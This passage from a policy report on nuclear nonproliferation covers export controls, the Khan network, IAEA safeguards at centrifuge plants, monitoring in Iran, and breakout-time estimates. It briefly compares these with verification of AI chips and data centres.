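A larger gap comes from the number of countries that can now make the goods. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states have some ability to make dual-use components for nuclear facilities. Only 48 governments belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so at least 60 of these potential suppliers are outside it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires them to have export controls too, but Albright and colleagues warned in 2013 that many emerging suppliers had few controls and showed little interest in the problem. They described China, which is a member of the group, as a special challenge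 because of its growing ability to make advanced goods.

The IAEA receives some trade information directly from states, because the Additional Protocol requires them to report exports of specified nuclear equipment. The agency can compare these reports with what importing countries declare. However, Acton wrote in 2016 that the IAEA's board had never considered proposals to update the protocol's equipment list, which dates from 1997.

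### The Khan network and Libya

When Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, he took Urenco's designs and information about its suppliers, so Pakistan knew whom to ask for parts. Khan later turned Pakistan's purchasing operation into a sales network, which supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea and offered it to Iraq and Syria. Iran received its first components in 1987 and Libya was still expecting deliveries in 2003, so the network operated for about 16 years. European engineers and businessmen helped run it, including several from countries with some of the world's oldest export controls.

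The network was nevertheless vulnerable because its customers depended on deliveries. American and British intelligence agencies had been watching it, and their information led German and Italian authorities to divert the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, to an Italian port in October 2003. They found crates of centrifuge parts on board. The licensing system had missed the shipment. A Malaysian company had made the parts, and Malaysia was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

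On 19 December 2003, Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It surrendered its centrifuge equipment, and according to a caption in the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age*, centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge, home of the K-25 diffusion plant. In February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Acton says the network is believed to have been only partially dismantled.

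The seizure probably strengthened the case for a deal but cannot have prompted the talks, which Libya had been holding secretly with Britain and the United States since March 2003. Kemp attributes Libya's decision to the removal of major sanctions, better relations with the West and some help with peaceful nuclear work. The seized parts made it harder for Libya to deny or understate what it had been buying.

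Libya's case is mixed evidence for monitoring trade as a way to get warning of a secret programme. Watching Khan eventually exposed Libya as his customer, but Kemp cites a US commission's 2005 report that the Libyan programme had gone undetected for about 16 years. A "disproportionately large volume" of American intelligence on Libya concerned what it was buying, and the agencies knew little about what was happening inside the country.

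Kemp also doubts that Khan helped his customers much. Khan's drawings were incomplete and were for a more difficult machine than a beginner needed. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have advanced faster on its own. He also thinks only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help good enough to speed up their programmes, and that this help came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan. He may be right, but nobody can observe how Pakistan would have done without the stolen designs. Acton notes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all run machines based on the stolen technology.

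### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the 2014 article that contains the comparison with K-25, that if Khan's customers could have managed without him, export controls gave less protection than governments supposed. The article examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, Kemp said the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

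Kemp studied the wider history of centrifuges to avoid learning only from the latest scandal. He found that 17 of the 20 countries began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen developed these machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp wrote that they had used only "a minimum of technical and human resources", which "many or most of today's developing countries" could arguably match. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all used smugglers, so studying them alone would make smuggling seem to be how centrifuges spread.

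In the study, programmes with known dates that worked without foreign help took an average of 25 months to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production, and most took between one and three years. American and British teams that started in 1960 had no more than 15 technical staff and finished in about 15 months. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but never had more than six people on the project. Most of this work was done in the 1960s and 1970s, before engineers had desktop computers, modern machine tools or the internet.

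These times do not cover making the machines in quantity or building and running a plant, which Kemp considers a larger but technically easier job. A country also has to organise the work competently. Kemp told MIT News that political and bureaucratic institutions in Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have held those countries back, and that export controls can make such problems worse.

Kemp did not think other restrictions on technology would solve the problem. One proposal would guarantee reactor fuel to countries that agree not to enrich uranium. Such a guarantee adds little for a country that already trusts the market, and a country that wants the option of building weapons has reason to refuse it. Another proposal would have several governments jointly own each enrichment plant, but the host country could still seize the plant or use what its staff had learned to build a secret one.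 Military attacks have a mixed record. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 appears to have strengthened Iraq's nuclear ambitions and pushed it towards centrifuges, which outsiders then failed to notice.

Kemp concluded that policy should focus on why governments want nuclear weapons. If a country feels threatened, others could offer security guarantees or try to reduce the threat. If it wants status, they could strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, partly by reducing their own arsenals. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb, and Kemp says the same is true of most countries with the technology. For many of them, building a bomb would endanger close economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation.

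Efforts to change governments' motives have not clearly worked better than export controls. Pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, but failed with Pakistan and Iran. North Korea accepted aid and security assurances in 1994, but its weapons programme later re-emerged. Libya disarmed, but rebels with NATO air support overthrew its government in 2011. Kemp cites American support for the Arab Spring uprisings as one example of events that could make other governments reconsider the value of nuclear weapons.

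### Replies to Kemp

Albright and colleagues wrote in 2013 that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had sought or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous 50 years "depended importantly on foreign supplies". Albright had made a similar point in *Preventing Illegal Exports* in 2001. Houston Wood, a co-author in 2013, had written with Kemp in 2008 about how hard centrifuges are to detect, so specialists who agreed on the technology could still disagree about what controls achieve.

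The two findings are compatible because they describe different groups. Albright and colleagues counted countries that wanted weapons by any route, while Kemp counted countries that worked on centrifuges, many of them officially for reactor fuel. Half of Kemp's twenty, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan and Sweden, were already industrial countries when they started. Export controls have mostly been aimed at Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which all bought from abroad.

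Kemp replies that buying was a choice, since Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya and South Africa had all begun their own centrifuge work before they received outside help. The disagreement is therefore about what such countries would have done without that help. Libya would almost certainly have failed, since it failed even with help. Kemp is confident that Pakistan and Iran would have succeeded, but neither completed a centrifuge program without help. The study also contains little about countries that tried to build centrifuges and gave up early, because such attempts leave fewer records. It shows that independent development is possible, and fairly quick for a competent team, but not how often countries that try it succeed.

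Export controls can also be worthwhile even if they don't stop every programme. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, points out that Kemp does not want to abolish them, and that Kemp thinks they force a country to solve more problems for itself and make high-performance machines harder to get. Kemp also accepts that other governments used the early detection of Pakistan's and Iran's programmes to obstruct purchases and delay the programmes. A delay of several years gives diplomacy time to work, although diplomacy failed in Pakistan's case.

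Overall, Acton judges export controls more favourably than Kemp does. Acton writes that stronger controls since 1991 have "almost certainly" helped to slow the secret programmes discovered more recently, though new suppliers and more complicated trade are weakening those controls. Acton also thinks that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars. Kemp estimates that the centrifuges for a plant making about one weapon's worth of uranium a year might cost less than $10 million, but this excludes the building, piping and control systems, whereas Acton's figure includes developing the technology. If Acton is right about the total, cost remains an obstacle for poorer countries, and export controls can raise that cost.

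### Machines made at home

Export records do not cover centrifuges that a country makes from its own materials in its own workshops. China began its centrifuge programme in 1961. After its first nuclear test in 1964, an American intelligence estimate confidently stated that China had no centrifuge technology, but Chinese histories that Kemp consulted show that engineers were already working on a second generation of machines. In the 1970s an informant told American intelligence that China had made weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. Analysts could not check the claim, and the state of China's programme remained unclear to them for almost two decades.

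Databases of illegal purchases also give a misleading impression of how governments acquire centrifuges. Albright and colleagues found that centrifuge equipment dominates cases of illicit nuclear trade, but a programme that buys nothing suspicious will never appear among them. A country with no suspicious purchases on record may have no programme, or it may no longer need foreign suppliers.

Successful enforcement could make future programmes harder to find. Kemp worries that if governments shut down the black market, countries that would once have bought from someone like Khan will do the work themselves, without the black-market contacts that might have exposed them. Albright and colleagues are less pessimistic, because even advanced countries often find it easier to buy specialised goods than to make everything at home. Trade records may therefore stay useful for some time, but a government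 that fears discovery could decide to accept the extra expense and inconvenience of making the goods itself. Export controls on AI chips would likewise become less effective if the countries they target learned to make competitive chips.

To count home-made centrifuges, inspectors need access to the workshops that produce the parts, as they had in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal.

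## Inspection practice at declared centrifuge plants

At most declared enrichment plants, inspectors have less access than the 2015 nuclear deal gave them in Iran. They check the uranium that enters and leaves, and see the centrifuge halls only on occasional visits. These checks can give good assurance about a declared plant, but governments did not design them to find a hidden one.

### What inspectors look for

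A state could misuse a declared plant by diverting some of the uranium it has reported, by bringing in unreported uranium to make extra reactor fuel that never appears in the accounts, or by enriching uranium above the declared level, perhaps to weapons grade. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for designers and operators, lists the timely detection of all three as the main aim of inspections.

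Enrichment above the declared level is the greatest worry, because highly enriched uranium can go directly into a weapon. According to Boyer's 2014 lecture, the IAEA aims to detect the production of one significant quantity of it within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium. Extra low-enriched uranium still matters, because a hidden plant could use it as feed. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed, Product, and Tails* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) estimates that enriching uranium from 3.5 to 90 percent takes about a third of the work needed to start from natural uranium. A hidden plant with such a supply could be about a third of the size.

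### Secrecy and the Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Inspectors can't easily rule out enrichment above the declared level without going near the centrifuges. But operators had reason to keep inspectors away, because the designs were commercially valuable and anyone who learned enough about them might help another country build centrifuges, as Khan had done.

In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands but were allowed only to stay outside. From there, the official explains, they could not assure anyone that the plant had not diverted uranium or enriched it too far. According to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, a study based on released government documents, for more than a decade disputes over access delayed agreement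 on a standard way to inspect centrifuge plants.

The project began in November 1980. Its members were the six countries with centrifuge technology that were willing to negotiate (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia), along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards under the NPT should include looking for undeclared activities at all. The members put that question aside and worked on practical measures.

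They had many possible compromises to choose from. An American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and aims for a planned plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and narrowed them to ten strategies. One idea was for the plant's own staff to carry sealed IAEA instruments through the building while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would then have needed proof of where each instrument had been and whether the staff had used it correctly. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the most technically difficult and might not be feasible.

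Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly owned Urenco, also struggled to agree on a common position. Walker writes that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

The project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Menzel (1984) published the details in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. An inspector can ask to see a cascade hall without advance warning, and the operator must open it within two hours. Boyer says these visits take place 4 to 12 times a year at plants with a capacity below one million SWU.

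Once inside, inspectors follow an agreed route. They look for changes to the pipes and for places where someone could add or remove uranium without declaring it. They can also measure the enrichment of gas in the pipes and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, sometimes take swipe samples. This works because inspectors mainly need to see the pipes, while the operator's main concern is protecting the design of the machines. If the route alone does not protect a secret, the operator may use curtains or covers.

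In January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced at the Fordow plant and found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling the IAEA. Measurements of the plant's declared uranium might have revealed the change much later, or not at all.

However, Boyer and colleagues point out that the 1983 agreement addressed diversion and enrichment above the declared level, but not extra production from undeclared uranium. An IAEA model approach from June 2006 included undeclared production among its main objectives, according to *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*, an Oak Ridge test report.

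This history is encouraging for inspecting AI data centres, where companies also have secrets to protect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that states have already accepted inspectors close to sensitive nuclear technology, so similar worries about AI should be manageable. This depends on first developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. The nuclear compromise also took more than a decade to reach, even among friendly governments.

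### Weighing, sampling and sealing

Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, around the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride. They check the plant's whole stock once a year and usually make shorter visits every month. The IAEA wants every shipment to be available for checking and aims to verify at least 20 percent of the flow, chosen at random.

Random selection makes tampering risky even though inspectors leave most cylinders unchecked. If a state had tampered with ten cylinders, a random 20 percent sample would include at least one of them about 89 percent of the time. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 20 percent, and inspectors would still have to detect the tampering when they measured that cylinder. But a government that badly wants to avoid exposure may find even a one-in-five risk too high.

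To check a cylinder, inspectors weigh it, often on the operator's scales after testing them with a known weight. Boyer puts the accuracy at 1 to 5 kg, which is at most 0.2 percent for a full product cylinder of about 2.5 tonnes. Inspectors then hold a detector against the cylinder's wall to measure gamma rays from the uranium-235. This is quick, but the uncertainty is 5 to 25 percent, partly because the detector picks up radiation from only a small part of the contents.

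For a more accurate result, inspectors send a uranium sample to a laboratory for destructive analysis, so called because it uses up the sample. This reduces the uncertainty to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, but shipping and analysis can take months. Boyer and colleagues add that inspectors were storing samples at the plant for a year before shipping them. If someone accidentally broke the seal on the storage cabinet, the IAEA could no longer be sure that anything inside was genuine.

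Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. If the seal on a cylinder is intact and the cameras have recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". A long gap in the record can destroy it, because the missing period can't be recorded afterwards.

Inspectors also check whether the plant's accounts balance. They calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

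MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is what arrived, Y is what left and PE is the measured stock at the end. If every measurement were perfect and nothing were missing, the result would be zero. In practice it almost never is, so inspectors must decide whether the discrepancy is larger than measurement error could explain.

Accounting for the uranium becomes harder as plants grow. Boyer and colleagues consider a plant with a capacity of three million SWU a year whose operator measures uranium to within 0.2 percent, the best accuracy the IAEA expects. Over a year, an error of that size in the enriched product would be about 0.7 of a significant quantity. The IAEA sets its alarm at three times the expected error, or about 1.9 significant quantities, and a loss of exactly that size would have only a 50 percent chance of triggering it. Inspectors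 therefore cannot rule out, from the accounts alone, that a large plant has lost enough material for one weapon. But the missing material would be low-enriched uranium, so the state would still need somewhere to enrich it further.

Inspectors partly make up for this with a "mailbox". The operator promptly records each cylinder's details in a file that nobody can later alter, and keeps the cylinder on site for an agreed time. Because the operator does not know when inspectors will come or which cylinders they will check, any false entry might be caught. Boyer and colleagues report successful trials at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, and, in the 1990s, at the Portsmouth diffusion plant.

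### Instruments that work between visits

A plant that receives four unannounced visits a year goes an average of three months between them. This is longer than the one month within which the IAEA wants to detect the production of highly enriched uranium, and operators can quickly switch centrifuges to making it. Monthly inspections outside the centrifuge halls help, but permanent instruments can monitor the plant continuously.

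Online enrichment monitors measure the enrichment of gas as it flows through a pipe. A detector counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and other sensors help to work out how much gas is present. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that one such device, in a trial by Los Alamos and Urenco, was normally accurate to better than 1 percent of the measured value, or less than 0.04 percentage points for uranium enriched to 4 percent. The device also detected changes quickly, though some of its readings jumped.

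American laboratories developed a later version and transferred it to the IAEA, according to the US nuclear security agency (NNSA, 2016). *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* describes a design that works outside the cascade halls, which avoids some of the old arguments about access. The IAEA began using an OLEM at Natanz in January 2016. A monitor measures only the gas in the pipe where it is installed, so inspectors still have to check that there are no other pipes.

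Unattended cylinder stations would automate much of the work that inspectors now do by hand. A station would identify each cylinder, weigh it, photograph it and measure the radiation from its contents. *Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes an eight-month test of a prototype at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina, starting in April 2015. The test compared two instruments, one that relied mainly on gamma rays and one that counted neutrons. Most scans took about seven minutes.

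The table gives the typical difference between the measured value and the operator's declared value, as a percentage of the declared value. The enrichment benchmark is the IAEA's target for handheld detectors, and the mass benchmark is its target for the new stations.

| Measurement | 229 typical scans, several plants | 66 cylinders from one Urenco plant | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, gamma-ray instrument | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.4–5.8% |
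| Enrichment, neutron instrument | 10.6% | 1.9% | 5.4–5.8% |
| Mass of uranium-235, gamma-ray instrument | 7.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Mass of uranium-235, neutron instrument | 7.4% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Both instruments did much better with cylinders from a single plant, because most of the neutrons come from uranium-234, a rarer isotope whose ratio to uranium-235 varies from plant to plant. A station at an enrichment plant would mostly handle that plant's own product, so the single-plant results are probably the better guide. The neutron count varied by less than 0.2 percent between repeated scans of the same cylinder, so a second scan could show whether someone had changed the contents since the first.

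The trial was less successful as a test of a complete station. The built-in scales failed during part of the trial, so Smith and colleagues used the operator's declared weights to calculate enrichment. Those results were not fully independent of the operator. The remote connection also failed at times, and a software fault corrupted the gamma-ray data for 14 cylinders. Smith and colleagues left out scans that nearby cylinders had seriously disturbed, although they expected less interference at a permanent site.

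The trial also included hardly any cylinders of natural uranium or waste, which make up most of the cylinders at an enrichment plant. They account for 1,256 of the 1,610 cylinders handled each year at the example plant that Boyer and colleagues describe. Smith and colleagues tested only three cylinders of natural uranium, and the gamma-ray instrument was wrong by more than 30 percent on two of them.

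Even so, automation could save inspectors a lot of work. Boyer and colleagues calculate that under the standard approach, inspectors would need to check 406 of the 1,610 cylinders and send samples from 109 to a laboratory. With accurate enrichment monitors and trustworthy readings from the operator's scales, they would need only 15 laboratory samples.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

None of these tools would have exposed Iraq's programme in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site. Iraq's safeguards agreement required the country to declare that work but gave inspectors few practical ways to look for it, as their routine visits were limited to agreed points in declared facilities.

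The IAEA could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but doing so was a serious political step. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

After Iraq, the IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, such as taking swipe samples at declared plants. Other improvements required new legal rights, so its board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and its research on making nuclear fuel, even if that research uses no nuclear material. The state must also declare workshops that make important centrifuge parts.

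Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access" to check this information. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the site. On a nuclear site, they can visit any building to make sure it contains no undeclared material or activity. They can generally visit a declared centrifuge workshop only to resolve a question or inconsistency.

These rights are far more limited than access to any place at any time. The IAEA must not check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets. The version of the protocol published by the UK government (2024) also requires the IAEA to keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum needed.

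According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Iran deceived the IAEA for twenty years through a "policy of concealment." During that time, it had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It later signed the Additional Protocol and applied it voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers.

### Following uranium and centrifuges in Iran

The 2015 deal gave inspectors more access than the protocol did. According to the United States Institute of Peace guide *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*, they could visit the enrichment plants daily for 15 years from 2016. They could also continuously monitor centrifuge production and, for 25 years, uranium mines and mills. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that these requirements supplemented Iran's ordinary safeguards obligations.

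Monitoring Iran's mines and workshops made a secret plant harder to supply. If inspectors could account for all the uranium Iran mined and all the centrifuges it made, a secret plant would need a hidden source of each. Every extra mine, factory or workshop would increase the chance that an informant or satellite imagery would expose the programme. The method depended on inspectors knowing about all the existing workshops and having a reliable count of the centrifuges at the start.

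The deal also allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute if Iran objected to an IAEA request to visit a suspicious undeclared location. Critics thought this gave Iran time to remove evidence. Uranium traces are hard to remove completely, as the Kalaye workshop suggests, but evidence of work that never involved uranium, such as making centrifuge parts, would be much easier to remove.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held on to the footage. In June 2022 it removed the cameras installed for the deal.

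For the next three years, inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure its stock of enriched uranium, but they could not tell how many centrifuges its workshops were making or where the new machines went. Even if Iran let them back into every workshop, they could not recover the missing years of camera footage. They would have to count the centrifuges again and rely partly on Iran's own records for those years.

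Inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants too after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent shortly before the attacks, but it has been unable to verify what happened to the material. The sites were hit again in a war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and in November the IAEA asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in the previous quarter.

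At a board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused the victim with the aggressor, in remarks carried by Iran's state broadcaster (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, Press TV, 2026). Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, but a government that expects further attacks has an incentive to hide what survived and where it is. Inspections depend on the state's cooperation, and bombing its plants can make that cooperation harder to get.

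### The track record of inspections

No state is publicly known to have secretly made weapons-grade uranium for a bomb at a centrifuge plant that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. This is good evidence that inspections deter misuse of declared plants, though a state might also choose a hidden plant because it is safer. It is much weaker evidence about activity elsewhere in a country. Baker found that the older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although governments discovered or abandoned every weapons programme involved before it produced a weapon.

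Baker found no known major failures where the Additional Protocol was in force. This is encouraging, although the record again excludes undiscovered plants. The good record may also partly reflect which countries signed up, because states choose whether to accept the protocol and those planning a secret weapons programme have the most reason to refuse.

Wider access also helps only if inspectors know where to look. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on its own analysis and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious sites. A tip can be wrong or politically motivated, as American claims about Iraq in 2002 showed. The IAEA can check a tip by asking to visit the site, but if the state refuses, the agency can neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion.

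## Models of breakout time at centrifuge plants

The switch to centrifuges also shortened the warning outsiders can expect from a plant they already know about. If a government uses a declared plant to make uranium for weapons, its breakout time depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast the plant can do it. Published estimates for Iran have ranged from about a year to less than a week, and much of that difference comes from uranium Iran had already enriched.

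### Why centrifuges give less warning

Whitaker gives start-up times of 10 to 40 days for diffusion plants and about an hour for centrifuge plants. These times also limit how quickly an operator can switch a plant to weapons-grade uranium, because the gas has to settle again at the new enrichment. According to Wood and colleagues, a centrifuge holds so little gas that fresh gas can replace all of it in less than an hour.

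Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel could start making highly enriched uranium within days. A diffusion plant could take a month just to settle into steady operation, and the IAEA aims to detect such production within that time.

Diffusion plants were slow to change but enriched uranium quickly once running. Georges Besse had enough capacity to produce one significant quantity every four to five hours, if its operator could have switched it to weapons material.

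### How the starting material changes the answer

The basic calculation is a division and an addition:

breakout time = separative work needed / plant capacity + set-up time

Set-up time covers any changes to the plant before enrichment starts. The formula used earlier for plant size gives the separative work, which falls steeply if the state already has enriched uranium. The table applies the formula to a small plant that can do 5,360 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium.

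| Starting material | Work for one significant quantity | Time at the small plant, without set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 SWU | 1 year |
| 5 percent uranium-235 | about 1,200 SWU | 12 weeks |
| 20 percent uranium-235 | about 540 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent uranium-235 | about 60 SWU | 4 days |

The figure for 5 percent material comes from *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) and assumes a slightly purer product. The figure for 20 percent material uses the rule of thumb that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, a rule given in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

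The last row assumes that the operator discards waste that still contains 20 percent uranium-235. This saves work but uses more material, about 49 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Recovering almost all of the uranium-235 would reduce the material needed to about 42 kg but double the work to about 126 SWU, which the small plant could still do in nine days. A state in a hurry would probably accept the loss of uranium-235 if it had material to spare.

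A large stock of enriched uranium also makes the assumed set-up time more important, because less enrichment remains to be done. An error of two weeks in the set-up time hardly affects the estimate if the enrichment takes a year. If it takes four days, set-up accounts for most of the breakout time, and outsiders usually know little about how long it takes. An estimate of breakout time for AI computing would have to treat partly trained models in a similar way, since they too are work already done.

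### Glaser's simulations

The formula assumes that a plant's whole capacity is available for any task, but operators arrange a fuel plant's cascades for low enrichment. They can get around this in two ways. Batch recycling leaves the cascades as they are and feeds the product through again. Cascade reconfiguration changes the connections to suit higher enrichment, which takes time but wastes less of the plant's capacity.

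*Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) simulated both approaches for a typical first-generation centrifuge. Wood and colleagues summarise the results for two plants, with about 2,000 and 5,900 machines. Starting from natural uranium, the larger plant could make about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year by recycling. Reconnecting part of the plant could raise this to more than 90 kg a year, but the rebuilding might delay the start of production by several weeks or months.

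At those rates, recycling would take about eight months to produce one significant quantity, and the reconnected plant would take just under four months plus the time needed for rebuilding. Reconnecting would therefore usually be quicker, though by less than the annual totals suggest. Inspectors could also see the rebuilding before the plant had made any weapons-grade uranium.

Enriched stocks made a bigger difference. Starting with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, the smaller plant could make 90 kg a year, about as much as the larger one made from natural uranium after rebuilding. The larger plant could make three times as much, or one significant quantity about every five weeks. Wood and colleagues consider this kind of breakout more credible, because a state could do most of the enrichment openly under safeguards and have little left to do when it broke out.

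They therefore proposed storing enriched uranium away from the plant and as an oxide, which centrifuges cannot process directly. The state would first have to retrieve it and convert it back into gas. But this would help only at small plants, since a state with a large one could break out quickly even from natural uranium.

### The large commercial plant

Goldston and colleagues examined a hypothetical plant of that larger kind, with a capacity of 4,000 tonne-SWU (four million SWU) a year, which could supply about 30 large reactors. The size is realistic, because Whitaker lists Urenco's plants at Gronau in Germany and Almelo in the Netherlands at 4,000 and 5,300 tonne-SWU, respectively.

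According to the simple formula, if the whole plant worked on a stock of uranium enriched to 5 percent, it could produce about nine significant quantities a day until the stock ran out. Goldston and colleagues call this case highly idealised. They also modelled a case in which the operator converts only one of the plant's eight units, with a capacity of 500 tonne-SWU. The other seven continue to make reactor fuel, which becomes the feed for the converted unit.

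In this case the plant could produce 12 significant quantities a month as long as it had natural uranium. If the operator had also saved ten days' production of 5 percent uranium, the rate would rise to 17 a month. The model allows for the inefficiency of using fuel cascades to make weapons material. This inefficiency roughly halves the production rate compared with the ideal calculation, and cuts the number of weapons a given stock can supply by a factor of about six. Goldston and colleagues still think the operator could perhaps finish the conversion and produce the first significant quantity within days. They offer their numbers only as a rough guide.

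At 17 significant quantities a month, the plant would produce one in less than two days. The IAEA's target of detecting highly enriched uranium production within a month would be far too slow, because inspectors could meet it after the plant had made more than a dozen weapons' worth. Visits to the cascade halls 4 to 12 times a year, the usual rate at smaller plants, would help little unless one happened to fall in the right week.

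Goldston and colleagues suggest permanent instruments rather than daily walk-throughs by inspectors. Each instrument would send a very short message, perhaps every six hours, to report whether it was working and whether a person needed to check something. Inspectors based nearby could then use their existing right to enter a cascade hall at two hours' notice. Short messages would also protect the operator's commercial secrets.

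The instruments would have to be extremely reliable. The plant would need 24 enrichment monitors, three for each unit, each sending four messages a day, or about 35,000 a year in total. If only one message in 1,000 were a false alarm, inspectors would get 35 false alarms a year from these monitors alone. The operator would soon object, and inspectors might start to take alarms less seriously. Requiring several independent signals before inspectors visit would help, which is one reason Goldston and colleagues recommend different types of sensor. They also want the IAEA to have its own measurements of gas flow, because it would share the proposed cylinder scales with the operator.

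If instruments could verify cylinders automatically, operators might benefit too, because they could ship their product without waiting for an inspector. A smaller stock of enriched uranium would then build up on site, which would itself lengthen the breakout time.

Even instant detection leaves other governments only days to respond. The IAEA's director general could call a board meeting within hours, and Goldston and colleagues expect that prospect to be a powerful deterrent, but the meeting itself could not shut down a plant. A breakout would also be fast at the plants of this size in Germany and the Netherlands, but they cause little alarm, mainly because other governments trust the two countries' intentions and alliances.

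### Estimates for Iran before and under the 2015 deal

Iran's plants were much smaller, so limits on centrifuges and uranium could still lengthen breakout time by a useful amount. Before the 2015 deal, analysts disagreed about Iran's breakout time, partly because they assumed different starting materials. The Belfer Center calculated that Iran's roughly 10,000 available centrifuges would need four to five months, starting from natural uranium. For the period before an interim agreement in 2013, the Arms Control Association gives two to three months. Iran then had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

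The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group run by the former weapons inspector David Albright, put the breakout time in late 2013 even lower, at 1.0 to 1.6 months. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, describe such figures as a realistic minimum, not a best guess. The simple formula gives times that are too short for Iran's relatively inefficient cascades, so they adjust it using detailed computer simulations. They also assume that 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a weapon, about a tenth less than the IAEA's significant quantity.

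American negotiators set out to extend Iran's breakout time to a year for at least a decade. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), they could trade one limit against another, for instance by allowing a larger stock of uranium in return for fewer centrifuges. The final deal allowed 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

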